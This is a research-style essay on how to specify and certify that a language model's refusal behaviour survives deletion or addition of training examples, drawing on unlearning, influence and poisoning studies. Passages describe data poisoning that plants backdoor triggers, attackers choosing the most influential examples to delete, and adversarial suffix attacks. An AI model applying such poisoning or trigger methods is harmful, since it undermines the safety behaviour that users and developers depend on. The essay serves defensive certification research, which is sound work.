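# Certifying that alignment survives the removal of training data

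## The proposal and the background it needs

A company runs a chatbot that it trained partly on conversations with its users. Some users ask the company to delete their records, which the law entitles them to do. The company removes the records, retrains the chatbot on the remaining data and releases the new version. The old version refused to explain how to make a nerve agent or how to track a former partner's phone, and the company now has to state whether the new version still refuses. It can test the new version on a few thousand harmful questions and count the refusals, but the result applies only to this deletion, and more deletion requests will arrive next month.

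The proposal would require a developer to prove that a stated safety behaviour of its model would persist if the model were retrained after any training examples were deleted or added, up to a fixed number. Few researchers have addressed this requirement directly. Most of the relevant results come from work on attackers who tamper with training data, on privacy, and on removing data from finished models, and applying them here requires some inference.

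### Where a model learns to refuse

Language models are trained in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and intermediate models for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The next stage, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens that the team picked to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. A short third stage teaches the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but is not yet a usable assistant.

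Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days in total on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost $2.75 million at market rates. Post-training took about nine of those days.

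Most of the measurable gain in safety occurs during supervised fine-tuning. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each stage with SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the fine-tuned model 3.0%, and the final instruction-following model 3.9%. On a second set, AILuminate, the figures were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%, so the later stages reversed some of the improvement. Safety examples make up only about 7% of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data, or 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations, according to Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), who reused the data in *Alignment Pretraining*.

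Experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that pretraining data, as well as post-training data, matter for the guarantee. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in several thousand scenarios. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, at about 1% of the pretraining text, cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. A gap remained after identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. They also ran something close to a deletion experiment, in which they replaced text about AI, roughly 9% of the pretraining data, with other text. Misaligned choices fell to 31%, so removing data helped in that case. These changes involved billions of tokens,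 though, so they don't show whether deleting a few hundred pretraining records would have any effect.

### Stating the behaviour and the change

A proof needs something exact to prove. An alignment property is a measurable statement about safe behaviour, for example that the model complies with at most 1% of a fixed set of harmful requests. The unsafe rate that Latif and colleagues use supplies the quantity. In slightly simplified notation it is

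$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[h(x,y)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $Q$ for the distribution of harmful requests, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model's distribution over responses. The function $h$ equals 1 when a judge, usually another language model, finds real help with the harmful request in response $y$, and 0 otherwise. The example property is then $R(\theta)\le 0.01$.

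Each ingredient can change the number without any change to the data. When Latif and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, without changing its weights, its unsafe rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. Language matters at least as much, and even a sound proof about English prompts would not cover their translations. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of 200 harmful English prompts, but it complied 13.7% of the time when they were translated.

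The data can change for different reasons, and who picks the examples depends on the reason. In lawful deletion, users pick them by exercising a right to have their personal data erased. In correction, the developer drops or replaces examples it finds to be wrong or harmful. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples to change the model's behaviour, and picks the ones that do the most damage. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which corrupting 0.01% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour.

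One definition covers all of these. A neighbouring dataset differs from the original by at most $k$ added or removed examples, and $k$ is the deletion budget. Ghitu and Wicker write the set of neighbours as

$$\mathcal{B}_k(\mathcal{D})=\{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}:|\mathcal{D}\,\triangle\,\tilde{\mathcal{D}}|\le k\},$$

where $\triangle$ collects the examples that appear in one dataset but not in the other. The counting has practical consequences. Replacing an example uses up two units of the budget, one for the removal and one for the addition. A single user with forty conversations in the training data uses up forty.

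### Certificates and tests

A certificate is a proved bound on behaviour over every allowed change to the data. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, put the condition formally. In shortened notation it reads

$$P\big(M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\big)\ \text{ holds for every }\ \tilde{\mathcal{D}}\in\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D}).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})$ is the set of permitted datasets, $M$ is the training procedure and $P$ is the property. The statement is about a way of training, not just one set of weights. Sosnin and colleagues hold the order of the data, the starting weights and the training settings fixed, so their certificates no longer hold if a developer changes any of these between runs. $P$ is chosen separately. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between guaranteeing that no output token changes and guaranteeing that no output from a defined harmful set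 appears.

Certification methods are sound but usually incomplete, in the terms Sosnin and colleagues use. A sound method confirms a property only when the property holds, while an incomplete one sometimes fails to confirm a property that does hold. Failing to obtain a certificate therefore does not show that a model is fragile.

Unlike a certificate, a test covers only some of the possible deletions. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, and exactly three of them, all written by the same person, teach the model to refuse requests for forged prescriptions. Any one of the three is enough to teach the refusal, and the budget is three deletions. A tester removes three examples at random, retrains the model, checks whether it still refuses, and does this 10,000 times. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three examples from 1,000, so the chance that any trial removes all three refusal examples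 is about 0.006%. Every test passes. Then the person who wrote them asks for their erasure, and the model stops refusing. A certificate for a budget of two is possible here, since two deletions always leave one of the three examples in place, but a certificate for a budget of three would be false.

Testing every combination is infeasible at realistic sizes. With 150,000 safety examples and a removal budget of ten, there are about $1.6\times10^{45}$ sets of ten to remove, and each would require a training run.

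Something like the toy example happens in real models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, with twelve runs for each way of choosing which to remove. Removing a random fifth barely changed the result. Removing the fifth they estimated to be least influential raised misalignment to almost 55%, while removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%. A tester who tried only random deletions would have concluded that the choice of examples did not matter. The experiment is limited as evidence here because the examples taught harm rather than refusal, and a fifth of the data is a far bigger deletion than a few users' records.

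### What unlearning guarantees

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training examples. Its usual yardstick is retrain equivalence, the standard that the unlearned model should behave like one retrained without the deleted data. Sosnin and colleagues separate the guarantees by strength. Exact unlearning yields a model identical to the retrained one, and the plain way to get there is to retrain. For Olmo 3 that would mean the full $2.75 million, or something like $440,000 at the same rates if the deleted records appeared only in post-training data. Approximate unlearning settles for a model that is statistically similar to the retrained one. Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proved bound on the statistical distance, commonly of the form

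$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in S]+\delta$$

and the same with $U$ and $R$ exchanged, for every set $S$ of possible models. $U$ is the outcome of unlearning, $R$ is the outcome of retraining, and small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ make the two hard to tell apart. The inequality has the same shape as differential privacy, a limit on how far one example can change the probability of any training result.

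The proof matters because unlearning methods that use little compute can fail to match the retrained model. Many of them use only the data to be forgotten, for instance by running training in reverse on those examples. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear models trained in stages, two models that saw the same data in different orders move apart exponentially fast under identical unlearning steps of this kind, so at most one of them can match the retrained model. In experiments with language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, the loss of mathematical accuracy from unlearning varied by more than 20% depending on the order of training. Certified methods avoid this problem by requiring more than the data to be forgotten, such as access to the retained data or preparations made during the original training.

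An unlearning certificate establishes that some data no longer influences the model, while the proposed certificate establishes that the model still has a certain behaviour. Either can hold without the other. If a company deletes every refusal example and retrains, it has unlearned those examples perfectly, but the resulting model may refuse very little. Ignoring the deletion request would preserve the refusals without unlearning anything.

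The two can also hold together and reinforce each other. Let $S$ be the set of models that violate the alignment property. If the behavioural certificate rules out every such model after retraining, then $\Pr[R\in S]=0$, and the inequality implies that the unlearned model violates the property with probability at most $\delta$. This follows from the definitions and is not a published result about language models. The argument also depends on the form of the bound. Sosnin and colleagues point out that current unlearning certificates mostly bound the distance between two models' weights, which does not translate directly into a guarantee about the model's outputs.

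### The initial case for and against

The argument for the proposal is that safety should not depend on a few examples that someone outside the company can have removed. Refusal can depend on few examples. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained with only 256 safety examples complied with between 2% and 6% of the harmful prompts in two test sets. If 256 examples can teach the behaviour, deleting a modest number of them might undo it. A set of 150,000 may contain enough repetition to be safe, but a developer would have to measure this to know. Influence can be concentrated in large sets too. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that training on just the 10–20% of examples ranked most misaligned could produce a worse model than training on the full mixed dataset. Developers cannot control which users request deletion, and an attacker would look for the examples that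 matter, so a guarantee covering all choices of deletions fits the problem better than tests on a sample of them.

However, certification requires extra computation and may obstruct changes that ought to happen. Ghitu and Wicker get their certificates by training many models on separate parts of the data and having them vote, and they report that this takes substantially more computation each time the system answers. Sosnin and colleagues use a single model and bound the set of weights that training could reach, but computing that set exactly is intractable for all but the simplest models. Methods like these work by limiting the influence of any few examples, which presumably limits a developer's corrections as much as an attacker's poisoned data. A developer with a certificate for $k$ deletions would also have a motive to resist request number $k+1$. Some removals may unavoidably weaken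 safety. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model stripped of detailed knowledge about security vulnerabilities may no longer recognise and avoid them. In such cases, a strict requirement to preserve alignment would conflict with the duty to remove the data.

### Existing rules

The nearest official work comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Its MLEAP research project, which published an interim report in May 2023, included work on verifying the robustness and stability of learning algorithms and the models they produce. If "stability" has its usual meaning in learning theory there, a bound on how much the result of training changes when one example changes, it is closely related to what the proposal needs.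 But the public summary of the proposed specifications does not mention a safety behaviour that has to survive a set number of deletions of training data, and a research project is not binding on anyone. Standards in other sectors and the AI laboratories' own safety policies may contain a closer match.

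## Stating exactly what must survive which deletions

No existing rule sets the wording, so whoever writes the requirement has to decide what counts as safe behaviour, which examples may be removed and how many, who chooses them, how to treat randomness in training, and which stages of training the guarantee covers. Versions of the requirement that sound much the same can be either impossible or trivial to meet.

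### The behaviour and its threshold

Output stability, as Ghitu and Wicker define it, is the strictest option: no permitted change to the data alters the answer at all. Let $f$ be the model trained on the original data $\mathcal{D}$, let $\tilde f$ be the model that the same procedure produces from a neighbouring dataset $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$, and let $f(x)[i]$ be token $i$ of the answer to prompt $x$. That token is stable for a budget of $k$ if

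$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}\in\mathcal{B}_k(\mathcal{D})}\mathbb{I}\big(f(x)[i]\neq\tilde f(x)[i]\big)=0.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the two tokens differ, so a maximum of zero means that no neighbouring dataset changes the token. An answer is stable if all its tokens are. Ghitu and Wicker define the stability radius as the smallest number of changes that alters the token. The largest number of changes guaranteed to leave the token unchanged is one less, and a rule should specify which of the two numbers it uses.

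Exact wording sometimes matters. One of their examples is a laboratory instruction to add 2.3 grams of copper sulphate and heat the solution to 60°C, where a small change in the quantity or the compound gives a different experiment. In their other example, about cleaning a kitchen surface, the safe answer starts with "You" and recommends bleach and water, while the dangerous one starts with "To" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. Changing the first word from "You" to "To" violates output stability even if the rest of the answer is safe.

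Output validity rules out only harmful answers. For a harmful sentence with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$, position $i$ is valid for a budget of $k$ if

$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}\in\mathcal{B}_k(\mathcal{D})}\mathbb{I}\big(\tilde f(x+t_1\dots t_{i-1})[0]=t_i\big)=0.$$

Here the model receives the prompt followed by the first $i-1$ tokens of the harmful sentence, and $[0]$ is the next token it produces. The condition holds if no neighbouring dataset makes the model continue the sentence at that point.

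Validity suits safety better because a model can phrase a refusal in thousands of ways, and nobody needs a guarantee about the phrasing. Stability also protects the wrong answers. If the original model explains how to make a nerve agent, a stability certificate guarantees that the retrained one will explain it as well. The definition of validity has a gap of its own, though, since it deals with one harmful sentence at a time. A certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" leaves "combine ammonia and bleach" open. A usable requirement has to define the harmful set through a judge, as the unsafe rate $R$ does, and count over many requests:

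$$R\big(M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\big)\le\tau\quad\text{for every permitted neighbour }\tilde{\mathcal{D}}.$$

$M$ is the training procedure and $\tau$ is the threshold, for example 0.01. The harmful-response rate may fall by any amount, but it must not rise above $\tau$.

A limit on the failure rate is easier to meet than a guarantee for each request separately. Suppose there are 100 harmful requests, and the refusal of each depends on its own separate group of $k$ examples and breaks only if the whole group is deleted. Deleting any $k$ examples then breaks at most one refusal, so the failure rate never exceeds 1%. But no single refusal is guaranteed to survive $k$ deletions, because deleting its group breaks it. Ghitu and Wicker use the same effect when they certify several prompts jointly.

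A 1% threshold lets a model comply with only four of SORRY-Bench's 440 basic harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran this benchmark five times on the same models with some randomness in the choice of each token, and the scores differed enough to affect a researcher's conclusions. The rule therefore has to specify the judge, the sampling settings and the number of answers per request along with the threshold.

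It also needs a condition on usefulness, because a training procedure that ignores its data and always produces a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass at any budget. Something close to this can happen by accident. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of harmful prompts in a training stage before post-training. When all the prompts were harmful, the model stopped complying with harmful requests entirely, but it also refused many more harmless ones. An ordinary helpfulness test on the released model is probably enough, since developers have commercial reasons to keep their models useful.

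### The deletion class and the budget

The deletion class should depend on who can cause a removal. For privacy requests, the class is the set of records about identifiable people. For licensing, it might be everything from one publisher, which can be a lot of data. According to Tice and colleagues, three public collections supplied the 150,000 safety conversations in the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data, so withdrawing the largest would remove at least 50,000. The same collections supplied 26,000 safety examples for the preference stage that followed. Because one source can supply both stages, the rule should count both uses.

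For a class $C$ and a budget $k$, the permitted datasets are

$$\mathcal{N}_{k,C}(\mathcal{D})=\{\mathcal{D}\setminus S:\;S\subseteq C,\;|S|\le k\}.$$

The set $\mathcal{N}_{k,C}$ contains only removals, so it is smaller than Ghitu and Wicker's set $\mathcal{B}_k$, which also includes additions. A certificate for $\mathcal{B}_k$ covers every deletion in $\mathcal{N}_{k,C}$, but a certificate for deletions does not protect against an attacker who inserts examples.

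After a company has removed $j$ examples, its original certificate still covers $k-j$ more, because every dataset it can reach with those removals is within $k$ changes of the original. So $k$ must be large enough to cover all deletions until the next certification. If 50 people a month ask for erasure, each has up to 40 conversations in the data, and the company certifies once a year, it needs a $k$ of 24,000.

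### Worst-case and random deletion

Suppose a post-training set has 1,000,000 examples, 5,000 of which teach refusal, and the deletion budget is 1%, or 10,000 examples. In the worst case, the deletion removes all 5,000 refusal examples and 5,000 others. If the model learns refusal only from those examples, the retrained model has nothing to learn it from. The remaining dataset is a permitted neighbour, so the requirement fails, and no certification method can change that. For such a learner, the budget must be below 5,000. If the learner needs at least $m$ refusal examples, no matter which, to meet the threshold, the budget can be at most $5{,}000-m$.

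If the 10,000 deleted examples are chosen at random, about 50 of them are refusal examples, almost always between 30 and 70, so more than 4,900 refusal examples remain. If only personal records can be deleted and the developer generated the refusal examples synthetically, the deletion removes none of them, even in the worst case. The same 1% budget can therefore remove all of the refusal examples or none, depending on how the deletions are chosen.

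| What may go | Who picks | Refusal examples lost |
|---|---|---|
| Any 10,000 examples | Worst case | 5,000 |
| Any 10,000 examples | Chance | About 50 |
| 10,000 personal records, with synthetic refusal data | Worst case | 0 |

A study of model rankings shows that a result can usually survive random deletions and still change after a much smaller, chosen deletion. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. It gives each model $i$ a score $\theta_i$, fitted so that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)})$. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes with the largest estimated effect and refitted the scores. Removing two votes out of 57,477,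 or 0.00348%, changed the top model. Both votes recorded unexpected losses by the second-placed model, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing a random 1% of the votes, about 575, left the top model unchanged in 77 of 100 trials, and removing a random 0.1% left it unchanged in 97% of trials.

These are evaluation data, not training data, and the ranking comes from a simple statistical model fitted to close scores. The result therefore does not establish how many training examples would have to be deleted to undo a refusal. It does show that a conclusion can usually survive hundreds of random deletions and still depend on two records. Rankings with wider gaps between scores were harder to flip. By analogy, a model with a harmful-response rate of 0.9% should be easier to push over a 1% threshold than one at 0.1%.

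To keep the requirement realistic, it seems better to limit the deletion class to what people can actually remove, and guard against the worst case within it, than to assume random deletion. Real requests are unlikely to be random. A group of contractors who wrote similar examples may withdraw together, or a news story may prompt one community of users to ask for erasure. A developer can test random deletion by sampling, but would need about 300 random deletions without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of deletions cause one. At the $440,000 estimated earlier for repeating Olmo 3's post-training, those tests would cost roughly $130 million.

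### One training run or many

Training is partly random, mainly in the starting weights and the order of the data, and developers control both with a number called a seed. A requirement could fix the seed and compare a training run with the run that would have happened without the deleted examples. Sosnin and colleagues' certificates take this form. Fixing the seed makes proofs easier, but it may not match what happens when a company retrains.

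Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 models of 1 billion parameters, varying the pretraining data, the pretraining seed and the post-training seed. Models with the same data but different pretraining seeds failed on noticeably different prompts. Repeating a run with its original seed on other hardware produced models that resembled the original barely more than a run with another seed did. Pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models failed, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, with wide margins of error. When the researchers varied the data, they replaced the whole corpus. Deleting a few hundred records presumably has a much smaller effect, which could easily be hidden by differences between runs.

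Changing only the fine-tuning seed can break a 1% threshold. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the harmful-response rate differed by as much as 2.3 percentage points between the seeds. Fraser and colleagues found a larger spread in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with no safety examples, which fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests depending on the seed.

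Averaging over runs removes this noise, but it can hide a bad run. If 99 runs have a harmful-response rate of 0.5% and one has a rate of 41%, the average is about 0.9%, and a company that happens to release the bad one has still met the requirement. A better version limits the probability of a bad run:

$$\Pr_s\big[R(M_s(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}))\le\tau\big]\ge 1-\beta\quad\text{for every }\tilde{\mathcal{D}}\in\mathcal{N}_{k,C}(\mathcal{D}),$$

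where $s$ is the seed and $\beta$ is a small probability of failure. This works if the company draws a new seed after it knows which records to delete. If it reuses a seed that an attacker knows, the attacker can look for a deletion that fails with that particular seed. The guarantee would then have to hold for all deletions at once with probability $1-\beta$, which is harder to prove.

### Which stages the guarantee covers

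A certificate for post-training treats the pretrained model as fixed, so it does not apply when someone asks for a web page to be deleted from the pretraining data. The alignment certificates of Ghitu and Wicker, for example, cover only changes to the preference data. Covering pretraining too would mean accounting for a new pretraining run, with all the variation that Chang and colleagues measured.

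Refusal depends heavily on post-training data. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) post-trained Llama-3.1-8B on the public Tulu 3 data, once in full and once without the safety examples. The second run is a real counterpart to deleting all 5,000 refusal examples. Without the safety examples, the average score on a set of safety tests fell from 88.2 to 49.6 after supervised fine-tuning, and from 80.1 to 48.4 after preference optimisation. Scores on general ability fell by 5 to 8 points. The safety score did not drop to zero, so the model got some safe behaviour from elsewhere, but far too little to meet a strict threshold.

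Teaching safety earlier can make a model depend less on safety examples in fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues put safety examples into midtraining and then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 instructions. Harmful requests to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded 5.5% of the time when half of those instructions concerned safety, and 7.6% when none did. For a model midtrained on the documents from Tice and colleagues, the rate rose from 7.3% to 14.5%, perhaps because those documents deal more with deception and power-seeking than with requests for harmful help. A developer using the method of Zhao and colleagues could therefore remove every safety example from fine-tuning and keep most of the behaviour. But the behaviour would then depend on the midtraining examples, which are also training data, and a guarantee limited to post-training doesn't cover their removal.

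Early safety training may also protect against deletions without protecting against additions. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. All the models became broadly misaligned, including the one that had been trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tests, but it is a reason to state separate budgets for deletions and additions.

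A complete requirement might read: "The developer removes up to 500 records about identifiable people from the post-training data, then retrains from the same base model by the stated procedure with a new seed. Whichever records are removed, the probability must be at least 99% that the new model complies with at most 1% of the listed harmful requests." The numbers are illustrative, but leaving any of them out would let a developer choose the easiest reading.

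### When the behaviour ought to change

Some deletions are supposed to change the model. Barez and colleagues list undoing the effects of poisoned data and correcting misaligned behaviour among the possible uses of unlearning, and the filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues showed that removing data can reduce misalignment. A rule that behaviour must persist could therefore preserve a fault. Mathematically, if $k$ examples cannot corrupt a model, $k$ examples cannot correct it either, because when one dataset is within $k$ changes of another, the second is also within $k$ changes of the first.

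This objection holds against output stability, because if the certified answer is wrong, no change to $k$ examples will fix it. Poisoned data are a less serious problem than they seem, however. Ghitu and Wicker do not assume that the training data are clean. If an attacker slipped in $k$ or fewer examples before certification, the clean dataset is a neighbour of the poisoned one, so a sound stability certificate guarantees that both produce the same answer and the poison did not affect it.

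The one-sided requirement avoids most of the remaining conflict. If deleting 200 bad examples lowers the harmful-response rate from 0.8% to 0.2%, the new model passes, but it would fail a two-sided rule that allowed the rate to move by only 0.1 percentage points. The one-sided requirement also allows other behaviour to change. Zahraei and colleagues found that safety training led models to quietly alter claims when summarising them. Removing the safety data made summaries on safety topics more faithful, by 2.2 percentage points after fine-tuning and 7.5 after preference optimisation. A developer could delete the examples that caused these alterations, provided that the harmful-response rate stayed below the threshold.

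Whatever the requirement permits, a certified training method may still weaken the effect of corrections as well as poison. Developers can respond by adding more corrective examples than the budget $k$, since they can write as many as they like, while an attacker or a group of users usually controls only a few. With a budget of 50, a developer can easily write several hundred corrections, but with the budget of 10,000 in the earlier example, it might need more than twice as many corrections as there were original refusal examples. This is a good reason to set the budget no higher than the expected deletions require.

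Exceeding the budget also ends the old guarantee, so the developer has to certify the corrected model again. The same should apply when lawful deletions use up the budget. The rule should explicitly require the developer to recertify when request number $k+1$ arrives, and forbid keeping the record because the budget has run out.

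## Measuring which training data a safe behaviour depends on

The sample requirement above allows 500 deletions. Before accepting a number like that, a developer needs to know roughly how many deletions it takes to change the behaviour. The direct way to find out is to delete some examples, retrain the model and measure the result. If deleting one particular set of 300 records pushes the harmful-response rate across the threshold, no sound certificate can cover 300 deletions for that dataset and training procedure. Retraining can therefore set an upper limit on the deletion budget, but it can't prove that any budget is safe.

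### Deleting examples and training again

Two training runs on the same data can give different results, so a useful experiment compares several models trained without the chosen examples against models trained on all the data and models trained after a random deletion of the same size. The random deletion shows how much of the change comes from having less data.

The bad-career-advice experiment by Paulo and colleagues followed this pattern. They trained twelve models per condition, combining four random starting points with three orderings of the data. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, on topics from boredom to a pan of burning oil. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 9 for alignment, and they counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned. A smaller dataset means fewer training steps, so they repeated some of the remaining examples to make up the missing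 steps. This hardly changed the results.

They also tried deleting much more than a fifth of the examples. Training on 5% of the 5,900 examples, or 295, produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them, even when they picked the 295 at random. Training on 1%, or 59 examples, had little effect. But repeating the 59 most influential examples until the number of training steps matched a full run brought back most of the misalignment. Repeating the 59 least influential ones barely raised it.

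This behaviour survived the random deletion of 95% of the training examples that produced it. If refusal is equally redundant, a developer could allow a large deletion budget. But this extrapolates from harmful training data to safe training data, so a developer would need to repeat the experiment on refusals before basing a budget on it.

Reading training examples is a poor way to find the ones a behaviour depends on. Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and ran WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, on the mixture. WildGuard separated the bad advice from the good almost perfectly, and better than their influence scores did. But deleting the examples with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more than deleting the ones WildGuard rated most harmful.

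Harmless examples can also hide the effect of harmful ones. *Concept Influence* describes similar experiments on datasets that were half harmless examples. A model fine-tuned on the full insecure-code dataset scored about 1 out of 100 for "evil" answers, but a model trained on only the most influential examples scored about ten times higher. A developer who tested only the full mixture would have seen almost no problem. Exposing the problem required deleting at least 80% of the data, so this risk matters more when a publisher withdraws a whole collection than when individuals request erasure.

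### Deleting the safety data

Those experiments mostly removed harmful data, but the requirement concerns the loss of data that teach good behaviour. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, reports a test of this kind. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on their full mixture and then without the safety datasets. The average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The eleven other scores, for skills such as mathematics and coding, each changed by less than two points, so a developer who checked only general ability after a deletion would have missed the drop in safety.

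The drop was about twice as large when Zahraei and colleagues ran the same test with the same data and base model. Differences in how each team measured safety, or in what it counted as safety data, could explain the gap. Either way, the dependence a developer measures is partly a result of the test, which is another reason for a requirement to name the test.

Even the number of safety examples can be uncertain. Tice and colleagues put it at 150,000 for the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data, but the counts in their list of datasets add up to 110,295. A developer needs an exact list before anyone can say how much of the safety data fits within a given removal budget.

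*Tulu 3* also includes an experiment that resembles a mass erasure request. Removing all of WildChat, a large collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, from the training mixture raised the safety score from 93.1 to 95.2. This is encouraging for privacy deletions, but the safety datasets were still there to teach refusal, so the result doesn't show what would happen if some of those were removed too. Those datasets also include prompts from real users, who might ask for erasure.

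The 2-point rise may also be noise. *Tulu 3* reports that the average over all skills varied by only 0.3 points across five training seeds for the 8-billion-parameter model, but by 2.6 points across three seeds for the 70-billion-parameter model. An 18-point drop in the safety score is much harder to explain as noise.

Apparently irrelevant data can affect safety too. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) deleted the 20% of the Tulu 3 data (about 188,000 examples) whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. They then fine-tuned three small models on the rest, with three seeds each, and attacked them by adding an optimised string of characters to each harmful request.

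| Model | All data | Without the 20% a judge rated least safe | Without the 20% with the most unsafe gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded. Deleting examples that a language-model judge considered unsafe made little difference, while deleting examples selected by gradient helped every model. Many of the deleted examples looked innocent, such as arithmetic word problems and solutions containing Python error messages. Reddy and colleagues say they have not shown that these features cause the loss of safety.

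Their deletion improved safety, so a one-sided requirement would allow it. A developer should worry about the opposite deletion, which removes the examples whose gradients least resemble unsafe answers. In the career-advice experiment, deleting the least influential examples made the model worse, and something similar could well happen here. If it did, a deletion class of only ordinary conversations could still contain records that matter for safety.

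### Deleting or changing pretraining data

Fine-tuning experiments are cheap enough to repeat. One fine-tuning run of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 took six hours on 32 GPUs, which would cost about $340 at the $1.75 per GPU-hour that Tice and colleagues assume. Training one of their own 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch cost about $35,000, a hundred times as much, and they trained each model once.

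The experiments show how far later training erases the effect of a change in the pretraining data. All the models in the table below went through the same post-training, and the percentages show how often they chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results with a system prompt that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the prompt |
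|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Without text about AI | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| With documents about misaligned AI | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |

Removing text about AI lowered misalignment by about 14 points in the base model but only 4 points after post-training, or 6 with the prompt. The documents about well-behaved AI lowered it by 35 points before post-training and 22 to 24 points after. Most of that benefit survived post-training, so a developer who relied on it would have a finished product that still depended on pretraining documents.

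In the bottom row of the table, the base model trained on documents about misaligned AI did worse than the ordinary base model, but it did better once both had been through the same post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen more bad behaviour in pretraining may be easier to correct later. Whatever the reason, a developer who deletes pretraining data has to rerun the later training stages before measuring the effect, because a test on the base model could show a change in the wrong direction.

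Each model was trained only once, so the 4-point effect of filtering could be due to chance. The margins of error that Tice and colleagues report account for different wordings of the questions but not for the differences between training runs that Chang and colleagues measured. The 22-point difference is more convincing, and the effect also appeared on 1,503 questions for which the team had written no matching training documents. On those questions, after post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 29.2% of the time and the model trained with the well-behaved documents 9.6%.

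The timing of the data also matters. Tice and colleagues trained one model on the well-behaved documents only in a final stage of one billion tokens, using about a tenth as many of them as for a model trained on them throughout. After post-training, the model with the late documents chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the other model's 13.2%. A budget that counts every pretraining record equally doesn't account for timing. Deleting 1,000 records from the last stage could matter far more than deleting 1,000 from the beginning.

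### Adding data

The best measurements of how few examples can change a large model come from poisoning studies. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

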